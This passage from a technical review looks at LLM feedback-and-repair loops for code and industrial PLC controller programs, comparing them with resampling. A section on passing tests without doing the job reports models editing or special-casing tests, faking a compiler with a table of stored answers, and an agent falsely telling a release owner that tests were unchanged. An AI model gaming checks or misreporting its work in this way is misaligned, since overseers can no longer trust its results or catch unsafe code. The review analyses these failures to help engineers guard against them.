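|---|---|
| Nothing new (resampling) | 68.3% |
| Rules already in the prompt, repeated | 61.1% |
| Advice matched to the failure | 85.3% |
| Advice for a different failure on the same task | 86.1% |
| One fixed piece of advice for each task | 86.1% |
| Matched advice and the old program, with a request to edit it | 21.4% |

Advice matched to the failure recovered 17 points more than resampling. Advice for the wrong failure worked just as well, although the margins of error allow a difference of about five or six points either way. The advice seems to have helped by providing useful information about the task, and there is no sign that it needed to address what had just gone wrong.

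If so, there is no reason to wait for a failure before giving the advice. On 700 new scenes, Aphale and Singh gave the fixed advice from the start, and first-attempt success rose from 19.3% to 36.9%. After six attempts, this method had solved 92.4% of scenes, compared with 89.6% for matched advice after each failure and 73.1% for resampling. The prompt used from the start also had a longer general instruction, which may explain part of the gain.

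The editing result fits Verma's account of anchoring, but the researchers both changed the instruction and showed the old program, so they can't tell which change made the result worse.

Unsuitable advice can be worse than none. In a task where the arm had to pick up a nut by its rim, the standard advice was to grasp objects at the centre, and recovery was 82.5% with that advice compared with 97.5% with resampling. With the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, advice made no difference on stacking, as both methods recovered the same 52 of 55 failures. Every retry started from a fresh scene, which is easy in a simulator but seldom possible in a running plant.

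### What a useful message contains

Ray and Goyal's text-adventure experiment shows how much the content of a feedback message can matter. In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the second command failed because the chest was already open. The researchers' test system, VeriHarness, could report this failure in four ways. The table shows the share of 50 games that each model won with at most four calls.

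| Message | What it contained in this game | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state" (counting from 0) | 28% | 16% |
| Location and observed value | A labelled record giving the position of the failed command and its text, "open chest" | 36% | 18% |
| The same plus alternatives, in prose | Sentences giving the position, the text and 12 commands that were possible at that point | 70% | 58% |
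| The same plus alternatives, as a record | The same information in labelled fields | 72% | 58% |

With the last message, the model replaced "open chest" with a command to examine the chest, took the spork and won.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the list of possible commands. Giving the location and the failed command without the list helped little. Messages written in prose worked about as well as those with labelled fields. Extra attempts did not make up for a poor message. On a subset of 15 games, Qwen won 4 when given the raw error, whether it had four calls or eight.

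The list was unusually helpful because the quests needed only two steps and the list could include the next correct move. The experiment also had no resampling condition, and the rejected plan stayed in the prompt every time, so the results show which messages work better than others but not that even the best one works better than starting over.

In engineering, a checker can list the alternatives when there are only a few. If a program refers to a sensor that doesn't exist, the compiler could return the names of the sensors that do. There are too many correct programs for a failed interlock test to list, but it can report the tank level, the pump's state and the requirement the program broke.

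Knowing where an error is may matter more in long programs than in plans of four commands. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a system called FLARE, in which a small diagnostic model predicts which lines are suspicious before the generator revises them. Its designers reason that a failed test is too coarse, and self-critique too general, to show the model where to make the fix. Naming the first error also helped GPT-4 in the Blocksworld experiment by Stechly and colleagues. Each Blocksworld action has only a few preconditions, so naming the one that failed reveals much of the solution.

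### When the tests have nothing to report

Feedback messages can help repair a program only if a test fails. In the 15 programming tasks that Ray and Goyal added, the one faulty program passed the visible tests, so none of the four kinds of message could help to repair it. A loop that resampled until the tests passed would have stopped at the same point.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, saw this problem in much larger programs. They asked coding agents to fix 200 reported bugs from open-source Python projects, with or without being able to run the project's code. For Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, running the code raised the share of fixed bugs by only 1.25 percentage points, a difference that chance could explain. Running the code also made Claude Code use more than twice as many tokens.

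One reason is that the agents' own tests rarely exposed a bad fix. Of the fixes that failed the official tests, 81–100% had passed the checks the agent chose to run. The agents also completed more than half of the tasks in a single edit, so there was often no later edit that feedback could improve.

The bugs come from SWE-bench, a public benchmark whose solutions may have been in the models' training data. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, whose training ended before one of the two sets of bugs was released. It fixed 10% of the bugs both with and without running code, but such a low rate is weak evidence about stronger models. These results do not mean that engineers can skip testing, because the experiment measured whether running code helped the agents write a fix, and the official tests were still needed to identify the bad fixes.

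### Sixty-six techniques on one model

Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, compared a much wider range of techniques against repeated sampling. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of ways to make model-written code more readable, faster or more secure. Kadam then tested 66 of the techniques, including prompts, feedback loops, teams of agents and extra training, on one model, Gemma 4 31B.

The comparison was *best-of-n* sampling, in which the model writes n drafts. The system discards drafts that fail the visible tests and ranks the rest using static analysers, programs that inspect code without running it. Best-of-n therefore uses outside evidence to choose between drafts but never shows that evidence to the model.

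One of the 66 techniques beat best-of-n on its own main target by more than the margin of error. Twenty-two did worse, and 43 showed no clear difference. Chance alone would produce about two wins in 66 comparisons. Yet 51 of the techniques appeared to improve on a single attempt, which is the comparison most readers of the original papers would have seen.

Best-of-n used about four calls per task, more than some techniques and fewer than others. When Kadam matched the number of calls more closely for each family of techniques, the count of techniques that came out ahead on every measure of their target rose only from 16 to 19. Neither count takes margins of error into account.

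This is strong evidence that published gains often come from extra attempts, but it doesn't show whether feedback helps a model repair a failing program. The targets were readability, speed and security, and many of the techniques use no feedback. The tasks also involved ordinary software, with no controller code or plant simulations.

A separate experiment on four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, included a loop in which the model revised its code to remove a static analyser's warnings. The revised code had about 60% fewer maintainability warnings than a single attempt and clearly fewer than best-of-four. But for all four models, a model acting as judge rated the revised code less readable than the best-of-four code. The feedback reduced the number of warnings, but there was no sign that it made the code easier to maintain.

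Of the 66 techniques, the 29 aimed at security had a similar problem. Code from 23 of them triggered fewer warnings from a security detector than code from best-of-n did, but only 6 of the 29 produced more programs that were both secure and working.

### Simulator feedback in engineering design

A simulator can report how far a design misses a requirement and in which direction, as well as whether it passes. For example, it can show that a temperature controller overshoots its target by 30% when the limit is 10%. In *Toward Engineering AGI*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 101 design tasks with this kind of scoring, including controllers, structures and circuits. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, passed 34% of the tasks on average in single attempts.

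The researchers then had models attempt 71 of the tasks repeatedly. After each attempt, the model received its previous designs with their scores, performance figures and simulation logs. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60%.

The paper does not compare the loop with ten fresh attempts, but its other results suggest that resampling would account for a good part of the rise. o3 attempted each of the 101 tasks three times. Of the tasks it passed at least once, it passed 61% all three times. Combined with the average pass rate of 34%, this means that o3 passed roughly 40–46% of the tasks at least once in three independent tries. It would probably pass more in ten. The loop ran on a different selection of tasks, so its results are not directly comparable with these figures.

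Neither approach worked for analog circuit design. Every model failed all five tasks in single attempts, and the models given simulator feedback still failed after ten rounds. A simulator can show that an amplifier's gain is too low, but a model that lacks the knowledge to design the circuit may be unable to use that information. Guo and colleagues examined failed designs from three models and attributed 55–67% of the errors to missing domain knowledge or broken constraints. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may have more knowledge of circuits.

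### When is feedback worth more than a retry?

The choice can be put as a simple calculation. On a task that the model has just failed, let p be the chance that a fresh draft passes and q the chance that a repaired draft passes. If a fresh draft costs c tokens and a repair costs r, then repair gives more passing drafts per token when:

q / r > p / c

If a repair costs 1.5 times as much as a fresh draft and 20% of fresh drafts pass, repairing is the better value only if more than 30% of repairs pass. A team can estimate the cost and pass rate of each method by running both on the same failed tasks. A draft can pass the tests and still be wrong, so the team should also compare what share of each method's passing drafts fail a stronger set of tests.

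Feedback has the clearest advantage when it supplies a fact that the task requires but the prompt lacks. Without that fact, p is close to zero and fresh drafts will keep failing. Feedback also helps when it narrows the next step to a few valid choices, as the list of commands did in the text adventures. There is also more reason to repair a draft when the model is capable and the draft is nearly right, particularly if the program is long and rewriting it could break working parts. The experiments with short programs provide little evidence about that case.

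A fresh draft is better than another repair when the feedback adds little beyond "wrong", or when a small model keeps returning almost the same program. The loop can detect this repetition by comparing consecutive drafts. It can then discard the old program and keep any useful fact from the test, as the robot experiment did.

The pump interlock gives an example of each case. Its first draft restarted the pump without a reset, although the request required one. The test result only repeated that requirement, so a fresh draft might have fixed the fault just as well. But if the prompt leaves out the sensor's range, every new draft may misread the sensor in the same way, so the result of a test based on the data sheet is more useful than another try.

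## When does further iteration make code worse?

A feedback loop can make a program worse in two ways while still reporting success. An edit can damage a property that no check covers, or it can pass a check without doing what the check is meant to verify.

Suppose a draft of the pump interlock contains a safeguard that nobody asked for. The level sensor reports 0 to 10,000, and its input card reports 32,767 if the cable breaks. The draft therefore stops the pump when the reading is below 2,000 (20%) or above 10,000. Then a new test fails, because a completely full tank gives a reading of 10,040 and the pump should be able to run. The model repairs the program by deleting the upper limit:

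```
before:  IF level < 2000 OR level > 10000 THEN pump_allowed := FALSE;
after:   IF level < 2000 THEN pump_allowed := FALSE;
```

| Reading | Situation | Pump should | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | Tank nearly empty (tested) | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| 6,000 | Normal level (tested) | Run | Run | Run |
| 10,040 | Tank full (tested) | Run | **Stop** | Run |
| 32,767 | Cable broken (not tested) | Stop | Stop | **Run** |

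The repaired program passes every test, but it now treats a broken cable as a full tank, so the pump can run dry. Raising the limit to 10,200 would have fixed the fault and kept the safeguard. The model could also have passed the test by adding an exception for the exact value 10,040, but the pump would still stop at 10,041.

### Programs that started out secure

Revisions can weaken a program's security unnoticed, because the program can lose a safeguard and still pass its tests. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten programs in C and Java that static analysers and experts had found free of vulnerabilities. GPT-4o then revised each program ten times in a row under each of four kinds of request. No person intervened between rounds, and no check rejected a revision. After each round, the researchers counted vulnerabilities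 using static analysers and manual review, and rated their severity with CVSS, a standard scoring method.

Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds of iteration. The original programs had none, so the increase must be measured from a later version, probably the one produced in the first round. Vulnerabilities of all severities rose from an average of 2.1 per program in the first rounds to 6.2 in the last three. In one case, the model removed the bounds checks from a memory function in the first round because it was asked to make the code faster.

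*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 24 tasks in Python and Java, each with its own tests. GPT-4o produced 96 chains of ten revisions, and the static analyser Semgrep counted the vulnerabilities. In 43.7% of the chains, the final program had more vulnerabilities than the original. The table compares the two studies by type of request.

| Request | Distinct vulnerabilities (critical), Shukla and colleagues | Chains that got worse, Chen and colleagues |
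|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 (29) | 52.8% |
| Make it faster | 124 (37) | 38.2% |
| Make it better, with no details | 67 (14) | 44.5% |
| Make it more secure | 38 (7) | 28.6% |

Asking for security did the least damage in both studies, but it still did some. In the first study, 27% of the security rounds brought a net improvement, but most of these were among the first three rounds, and later rounds cancelled the gains. The model often replaced standard encryption routines with its own faulty ones. The percentages in the last column are approximate at best. Dividing 96 chains among four requests gives 24 chains each, and none of the four rates corresponds to a whole number of chains out of 24.

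Chen and colleagues explain the decline as *specification drift*. In each round, the model balances several goals, such as new functions, speed, readable code and security. The latest request emphasises one goal, and tests usually check that the program still works. If security is only an instruction in the prompt, no check prevents a revision from weakening it slightly, and the next round starts from the weakened program. For example, a model asked to simplify some code deleted a function that validated user input. Two static analysers reported no problems because the remaining code matched none of their patterns for known vulnerabilities.

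### Why another study found improvement

Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025) got the opposite result in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*. Five open models wrote programs for 1,404 requests, and a rule-based detector listed the weaknesses it found. The models used this list to revise their code over three rounds. The share of secure programs rose from 70.7% to 79.4%, with gains of 6.0, 1.7 and 1.0 percentage points in successive rounds.

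Much of the disagreement comes from the starting point. Let s be the share of programs that are secure, f the chance that a round fixes an insecure one, and d the chance that it damages a secure one. After one more round:

new share = s(1 − d) + (1 − s)f

*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) gives the same formula for correct answers in general. A further round helps only while s is below f/(f + d). If f is 25% and d is 3%, that limit is about 89%. A set of programs that starts at 70% secure rises to 75.4% after one round, while a set that starts at 100% falls to 97%. Repeated rounds bring both sets close to 89%. Shukla and colleagues started at 100%, so security could only stay the same or fall.

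In practice, f and d also change as the loop runs. The loop fixes the easy faults first, so f falls. Shukla and colleagues found that programs gained vulnerabilities as they became more complex, which would raise d. The limit therefore drops in later rounds, and a loop that improved the code at first can start to make it worse.

The loops also differed in goal and length. Datta and colleagues asked for security in every round, told the model which weaknesses to fix, and stopped after three rounds. The other two teams mostly asked for something other than security and continued for ten rounds.

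Measurement also explains some of the gap. Datta and colleagues used the same detector to give feedback and score the result, so a revision that merely avoided the detector's patterns counted as a repair. They also didn't test whether the revised programs still worked. The results also depend on which vulnerabilities are counted. When Chen and colleagues counted only high and critical vulnerabilities in code from newer models, just 10.5% of chains got worse with GPT-5-Nano and 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a separate model reviewer found more reliability problems, such as resource leaks and unfinished functions, in 42.5% and 52.5% of those chains, respectively.

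### Turning safeguards into constraints

The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose is to turn each safeguard into something a program can check. Before each revision, the system lists *anchors*, which are pieces of code that must survive, such as a validation function, a permission check or a safe form of database query. It finds them by name, by pattern and by tracing how user input reaches sensitive operations. A revision must then pass four gates:

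1. All tests pass.
2. The static analyser reports no new serious vulnerability.
3. The change stays below a size limit.
4. Every essential anchor is still there.

If a revision fails, the model gets a report of what it broke and tries again. When its retries run out, the system goes back to the last accepted version. The system also saves short lessons from past failures to use in later prompts.

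The researchers compared this system with simpler protections on GPT-5-Nano. Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the programs before and after for security faults that static analysis might miss. The table shows the share of chains that ended with more faults than they started with.

| Protection | More serious faults, static analyser | More security faults, model reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
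| Security instructions in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| Reject if a test fails | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Reject if the analyser finds a new fault | 0% | 20.8% |
| Both gates | 0% | 12.5% |
| Full system with anchors | 0% | 2.1% |

The zeros in the middle column are expected because those systems rejected any revision that the analyser flagged. The last column is more informative, and only the anchors made a large difference there. Chen and colleagues suggest that a static-analysis gate makes matters worse because a clean scan leads the model to make bigger changes. But if each method ran 96 chains, which would fit the percentages, the rise from 12.5% to 20.8% is a rise from 12 chains to 20, which could be chance. The fall to 2 chains with the anchors is less likely to be chance.

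The full system completed 77% of the requested changes, compared with 100% without protection. That is a reasonable trade-off for an interlock, because a rejected edit leaves the old program in place. However, each task involved only a single file, and an anchor protects only the safeguards that the system detects. In the pump example, the system would have to identify the upper limit on the reading as a safeguard.

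### Do current agents still damage their own code?

Newer agents write much better code, but they still have trouble extending it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent received new requirements and its own earlier code, but no tests. The best model, GPT-5.5, met all the new requirements at 28.1% of stages, but met both the new and the old ones at only 14.8%. So in nearly half of the stages where the new work was right, the program failed an earlier requirement that it had either stopped meeting or never met.

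The code also became harder to maintain. In 77% of runs, a growing share of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated. The same happened over time in 53% of 473 human-maintained projects. Instructions to write clean code reduced these problems at the start but generally didn't slow their growth. Each stage added new features, so this is evidence about extending programs rather than repeatedly repairing them.

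Existing faults can also spread. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that frontier agents copied vulnerabilities from nearby code into new code, and that prompts could reduce this but not prevent it. A vulnerability from an early round can therefore be copied in later rounds. The paper also reports that the agents often recognised the faults when asked to review their work.

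Agents also miss security requirements when nobody states them. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, 186 feature requests for which human programmers had once written insecure code. The agents could run their code and revise it for up to 200 steps. The most successful agent, built on Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 57% of the requests, but code that was also secure for only 11.8%. Telling it which type of weakness to avoid raised the share of requests with working and secure code to 15.1%, but lowered the share with working code to 55.4%. In October 2026, Kadam found that security improves as models become more capable, but that frontier agents still wrote working but insecure code for about four in ten of these requests.

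### Passing the test without doing the job

A loop that runs until the tests pass stops after any change that makes them pass. That change could be the intended solution, an edit to the tests, a special case for their inputs, or a stored copy of the expected answers.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models take these shortcuts. It altered the tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the written request, then told the models to follow the request and to stop if they found a faulty test. Any program that passed had therefore broken the instructions. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short contest problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9% of the time.

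One method was to create an object that counted as equal to any text it was compared with, so that two contradictory tests both passed. Claude models mostly edited the tests. Giving the models several submissions with feedback, instead of one, raised the average rate of such cheating from 33% to 38%, while success on the unaltered tasks rose from 80% to 83%. The researchers also tried several ways to reduce it:

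| Change | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|
| Strict instructions, contest problems | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1%, o3 from over 85% to 33% |
| Strict instructions, software projects | GPT-5 fell from 66% to 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12%; much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Tests that the model can read but not change | Prevented edits to tests but not special cases |
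| Hidden tests | Almost none, but the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks |

The option to stop is easy to add to any loop, and it suits safety-relevant work because a person has to decide what to do anyway when a test contradicts the request.

These rates come from tasks with no honest way to pass, so they don't show how often models cheat in normal work. Other measurements are much lower. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) examined 504 steps of ordinary programming by four agents. No agent marked a test to be skipped, and no agent's version of the tests passed when the original tests failed.

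Current models can still hand over work with a weakened test without reporting the change. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a staged case in which someone had loosened a failing test so that it accepted either of two answers. Claude Opus 5.5 took over the work and noticed the loosened test, but told the person responsible for the release that the tests had not changed. It hadn't opened the change log, which would have shown the edit.

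### Visible tests in larger programs

A large program can pass every visible test and still fail when its features are used together, even if the agent did not deliberately game the tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 systems to build, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests for individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden scores grew with the size of the program. One database passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its features did not share information with each other.

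The researchers call this whole gap "reward hacking", but they found that deliberate exploits were rare, and much of the gap may reflect a lack of skill. In the clearest exploit, the agent wrote a 2,900-line table of stored results instead of a compiler. It had produced those results by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

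More rounds did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. Making the visible tests more demanding cut the gap from 35 points to 9 for the database but widened it by 25 points for the C compiler. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes a related failure in which agents asked for a software library passed the tests with a throwaway demonstration and left the library unused or missing.

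Model judges create the same incentive. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) had one model write and score essays, and measured hacking as the gap that emerged between the model's scores and those of human readers using the same criteria. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that began to copy the keywords a judge rewarded. Four rounds of stricter scoring instructions did not improve a separate judge of code quality, which improved only when it had to write its reasons before its score.

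### Rules for running the loop

Every check should run again after every edit, including checks that passed earlier. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), models lost earlier functions as a conversation went on, especially after requests for error handling. Testing each new version against the earlier requirements, with one retry from the last version that passed, reduced the losses. Relying on later iterations to repair the damage is less effective. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) counted 2,639 cases in which a repair to server and network configuration files broke a check that had passed, and only 36.6% of those checks passed again later. SemaPLC, a system for industrial controller code, cancels old verdicts after an edit.

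Rerunning the tests would not have caught the removal of the range check from the pump program, because no test covered that check. Engineers need to list such safeguards before the loop starts, then either write a test for each or have a person approve any edit that removes one.

Some tests should stay hidden from the model. A hidden test with a reading of 32,767 would have exposed the bad repair. Hidden tests also catch losses that visible ones miss. In Kadam's re-evaluation, a loop that had to pass public tests still lost up to 9.94 points on a fuller set. If the loop returns details of a hidden failure to the model, or uses the hidden tests many times to choose between versions, the code gradually becomes fitted to those tests too. A last set should therefore remain unused until the final decision.

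Rounds need a limit, but the evidence doesn't support one number for every task. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) notes that developers usually choose three or five arbitrarily. Arimbur found that two rounds of repair captured most of the gain on short programs. Three rounds gave the best trade-off for the configuration files, and Shukla and colleagues advise no more than three without human review. Datta and colleagues suggest one round for every program and more only for those that still fail, which also keeps the loop from damaging programs that are already right. A team can set its own limit by running the loop on programs with known faults, counting repairs and new damage in each round, and stopping when the new damage equals the repairs.

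The loop should return the best version it has produced, which may not be the last. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) tested this idea on written answers. The fifth version beat the second in only 33% of comparisons when a model kept revising without a judge, but in 81% when a judge had to approve each change.

The loop must not choose the best version by its score on the visible tests. In the SpecBench run that produced the fake compiler, the search discarded an earlier, real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, because the fake one, a table of stored answers, scored 97% on the visible tests. An interlock also has to pass every mandatory check, so if no version does, the loop should return nothing and leave the existing program in the controller.

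## How well do these loops work for industrial controller code?

Unlike a Python function, which usually runs once and returns an answer, a PLC program runs in full every few milliseconds, and each run can depend on what earlier runs left in memory. A controller program can therefore compile and finish a test with the right outputs, even if it set wrong ones earlier in the test.

### What happens in a scan

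In each scan, a PLC runs its program from top to bottom. Engineers write many of these programs in Structured Text, a language that resembles Pascal and belongs to the international standard IEC 61131-3. The core of the pump interlock could look like this:

```
IF level < 2000 THEN tripped := TRUE; END_IF;
IF reset AND level >= 2000 THEN tripped := FALSE; END_IF;
pump := start AND NOT tripped;
```

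The variable `tripped` keeps its value from one scan to the next, which keeps the pump off after the level recovers. The order of the lines also matters. If the last line came first, it would use the value of `tripped` from the previous scan, so the pump would stop one scan late.

That delay would not harm a pump, since a scan may last only 10 milliseconds, but a wrong order can also destroy data. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shift register written by GPT-4o. A shift register moves a row of stored bits along by one place, for instance to track a faulty part down a conveyor.

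```
GPT-4o's order:        correct order:
Q0 := D0;              Q3 := Q2;
Q1 := Q0;              Q2 := Q1;
Q2 := Q1;              Q1 := Q0;
Q3 := Q2;              Q0 := D0;
```

If all four bits are 1 and the new value is 0, the correct program gives 0111. GPT-4o's program copies the new 0 into the first bit and then into each of the others, which gives 0000. Both programs compile, and in the test they ended with the same outputs because a reset cleared the register two scans later.

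Timers cause similar faults. A timer is a *function block*, a reusable piece of code with its own memory, and the program has to give it current inputs before calling it. One generated program for a motion-activated light called the timer before passing it the new sensor reading, so the light came on one scan late.

On 301 tasks, Chen and colleagues compared generated programs with reference programs after every scan. Across eight models and four generation methods, 84% of the programs compiled, but only 72% matched the reference after every scan. Among 157 programs that ran but gave wrong outputs, the most common faults were in how the program updated its outputs (43 programs), in arithmetic or limits (35), and in timing or the order of calls (25). Comparing only the last scan would have missed 98 of the 157 programs, and comparing every fifth scan would have missed 34.

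### Three early loops

The first well-known loop for PLC code relied mainly on a compiler. In *LLM4PLC* (2024), Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues had a model plan the program as states and transitions, then write the code. The open-source compiler MATIEC checked the syntax. The loop returned one error at a time to the model, because a single missing semicolon can cause several later errors. An engineer could also comment on the draft.

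LLM4PLC also used the model checker nuXmv, a program that searches the states a system can reach for one that breaks a stated rule. However, nuXmv checked a description of the design that the language model had written separately from the code. If the two differed, a proof about the description would not apply to the code.

In the paper's headline result, the share of 40 test files that compiled ("generation success") rose from 47% to 72%. This doesn't show that the programs controlled anything correctly, but Fakih and colleagues did run one verified program on a small model factory, where it operated a storage rack.

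*Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) moved the formal check to the code itself. One model call retrieves reference material, another ranks several plans, and a third writes the program. Once the program compiles, a formal tool checks its properties. In the paper's example, two buttons control a light, and the property requires the light to be on whenever a scan ends with the first button on and the second off. When a check fails, a debugging agent turns the error report into advice for the next draft. After a set number of failures, the loop moves to the next plan.

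These loops can use PLCverif as the formal tool, which translates PLC programs into a form that model checkers can read. CERN developed it because faulty control logic can damage equipment or injure people (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, *PLCverif*, 2022).

Another obstacle is that each manufacturer has its own version of Structured Text. Siemens alone adds hundreds of functions. *AutoPLC* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gave the model a library of these functions and examples of working code, and took compiler errors from the manufacturers' own software. The loop repairs faulty declarations first, since one undefined name can produce many errors. On 914 tasks, more than 90% of its programs compiled, at an average cost of $0.13 per task. Without the loop, 27% of Claude 3.5's programs compiled on Siemens software and 58% on CODESYS, another widely used platform. The compiler was the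 loop's only outside check, so the loop could not have caught the shift-register fault. On 23 tasks from Agents4PLC with formal properties, 78% of AutoPLC's programs passed.

### How SemaPLC decides that a program is finished

*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that also runs the program and watches its outputs. The manufacturers Midea and KUKA developed the loop with academic co-authors.

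1. The system reads the existing project and collects its variable names, function blocks and build settings. The model may edit only the requested part.
2. The model writes a draft.
3. The model reviews the draft against the request, using a checklist that the developers wrote. The list covers outputs that no line of code sets, the order of priority between competing commands, and dangerous actuator positions during an alarm.
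4. A compiler builds the draft together with the rest of the project. If this fails, the model repairs the earliest error and compiles again.
5. The system loads a test copy into a running PLC environment, forces the inputs to chosen values and compares the outputs with what the request requires.
6. A gate accepts the draft only if the log confirms every required pass. If the model reports a pass that the log does not support, the gate treats that check as not done.
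7. If a check fails, the model gets the diagnosis and edits the program. Each check allows at most two repairs, and any edit cancels all earlier verdicts. If the repairs or the overall budget run out, the system reports the task as incomplete.

The gate also checks that the delivered file is identical to the one that last compiled. Together, these rules prevent two common failures: a model reporting tests it never ran, and a late edit being accepted because an earlier version passed.

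These loops do not ensure that the tests are right. The model reviews its own work against the checklist and also works out the expected outputs for the runtime test, so both checks can repeat its misreading of the request. Chen and colleagues found that wrong expected outputs are common in tests that models write for PLC code. They ran 138 valid sets of model-written tests on programs known to be correct, and only 75 sets accepted the correct program in every case.

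### A setpoint with two causes

An example from a coking refinery shows what the runtime test adds. The control program must set a value, the setpoint, to 500 when the flow is low and to 2500 when the flow transmitter is faulty. If both happen, the fault has priority. The programs from LLM4PLC and AutoPLC did not compile. The one from Agents4PLC compiled, but in simplified form its logic was:

```
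IF fault    THEN setpoint := 2500; END_IF;
IF low_flow THEN setpoint := 500;  END_IF;
```

When both conditions hold, the second line overwrites the first. SemaPLC's draft also compiled, but it used the same fixed setpoint for both causes.

| Low flow | Transmitter fault | Required | Agents4PLC | SemaPLC before repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 500 | 500 | **2500** |
| No | Yes | 2500 | 2500 | 2500 |
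| Yes | Yes | 2500 | **500** | 2500 |

When SemaPLC's runtime test forced the low-flow condition, the value was 2500 instead of 500. The model then changed the program to choose the setpoint according to the cause, and the system compiled and tested it again. Tu and colleagues measured SemaPLC's error in a running program, but they inferred the Agents4PLC program's error from its code.

The table also shows why the choice of test cases matters. Testing each condition alone exposes SemaPLC's fault but misses the overwriting bug, which appears only when both conditions hold. This can easily happen in a plant, since a faulty transmitter may also report low flow.

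### Results with seven models

Tu and colleagues tested the four systems with seven language models. One set of 117 tasks required a single self-contained program or function block, which a formal tool then checked. Another 65 tasks required one section of an existing plant project. The behaviour score for these 65 tasks is the average share of outputs that matched those of a hidden reference program when both programs ran. A program that failed to build or run scored zero.

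| System | Formal pass, mean | Formal pass, GPT-5.5 | Behaviour in project, mean | Behaviour in project, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | 30.2% | 44.4% | 22.4 | 54.5 |
| AutoPLC | 62.4% | 79.5% | 31.4 | 61.1 |
| Agents4PLC | 63.9% | 78.6% | 30.3 | 63.6 |
| SemaPLC | 72.6% | 82.1% | 52.2 | 65.4 |

SemaPLC scored highest on both measures with every model. Without its tools and PLC instructions, the same agent averaged 55.3% on the formal tasks.

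SemaPLC's advantage depends heavily on the model. With MiniMax-M2.7, it scored 31.3 for behaviour in a project, compared with 4.5 for the best competitor. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, its lead over Agents4PLC was 1.8 points, roughly equal to one fully correct task out of 65. The researchers did not repeat the runs, so this difference could be chance. Most of the benefit seems to come from helping weaker models produce programs that build and run. This is still useful in industry, where companies may prefer a model they can run on their own computers. KUKA and Midea run two DeepSeek models this way to keep plant data in-house.

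### What each check adds

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the researchers added the checks one after another on the 65 project tasks.

| Checks in the loop | Programs that compiled | Behaviour score | Tokens per task | Model requests per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 23.1 | 34,000 | 8.9 |
| Specification review | 70.8% | 30.3 | 60,000 | 14.6 |
| Review and compilation | 83.1% | 43.7 | 74,000 | 25.5 |
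| Review, compilation and runtime test | 84.6% | 54.1 | 129,000 | 47.8 |

Compilation used the fewest extra tokens for each point gained, about 1,000, compared with about 3,600 for the review and about 5,300 for the runtime test. The runtime test hardly changed the number of programs that compiled, but it raised the behaviour score by 10.4 points, so it improved something the compiler could not check. The order of the steps may affect these figures, because a review after compilation would have had different faults left to find.

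The full loop used almost four times as many tokens as the version without checks. The experiment did not compare it with fresh drafts at a matched budget, so some of the gain may come from having more attempts. Chen and colleagues separated these effects in a loop of their own, CycleGen, with eight models:

| Method | Correct in every scan | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| One draft | 74.6% | 1,929 |
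| First of five drafts that passes the compiler's check | 79.9% | 9,740 |
| The same, after repairing compiler errors | 81.7% | 11,922 |
| The same, choosing the draft by model-written tests | 83.3% | 18,197 |

Extra drafts accounted for 5.3 of the 8.7 points gained, and repair and tests accounted for the rest. Going from five drafts to eight brought no further improvement. Each task was a single block of code, so feedback may be more valuable in a full project, where a new draft can repeat the same wiring mistake.

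### What the scores mean for safety

In the SemaPLC study, a program gets a "formal pass" if it satisfies at least 80% of the properties for its task, a threshold taken from Agents4PLC. The tasks have about five properties each, and on a task with five, a program can fail one and still pass. For the pump interlock, the failed property could be the rule that stops the pump when the tank is nearly empty.

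The behaviour score also hides differences between failures. With all three checks switched on, the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed like this:

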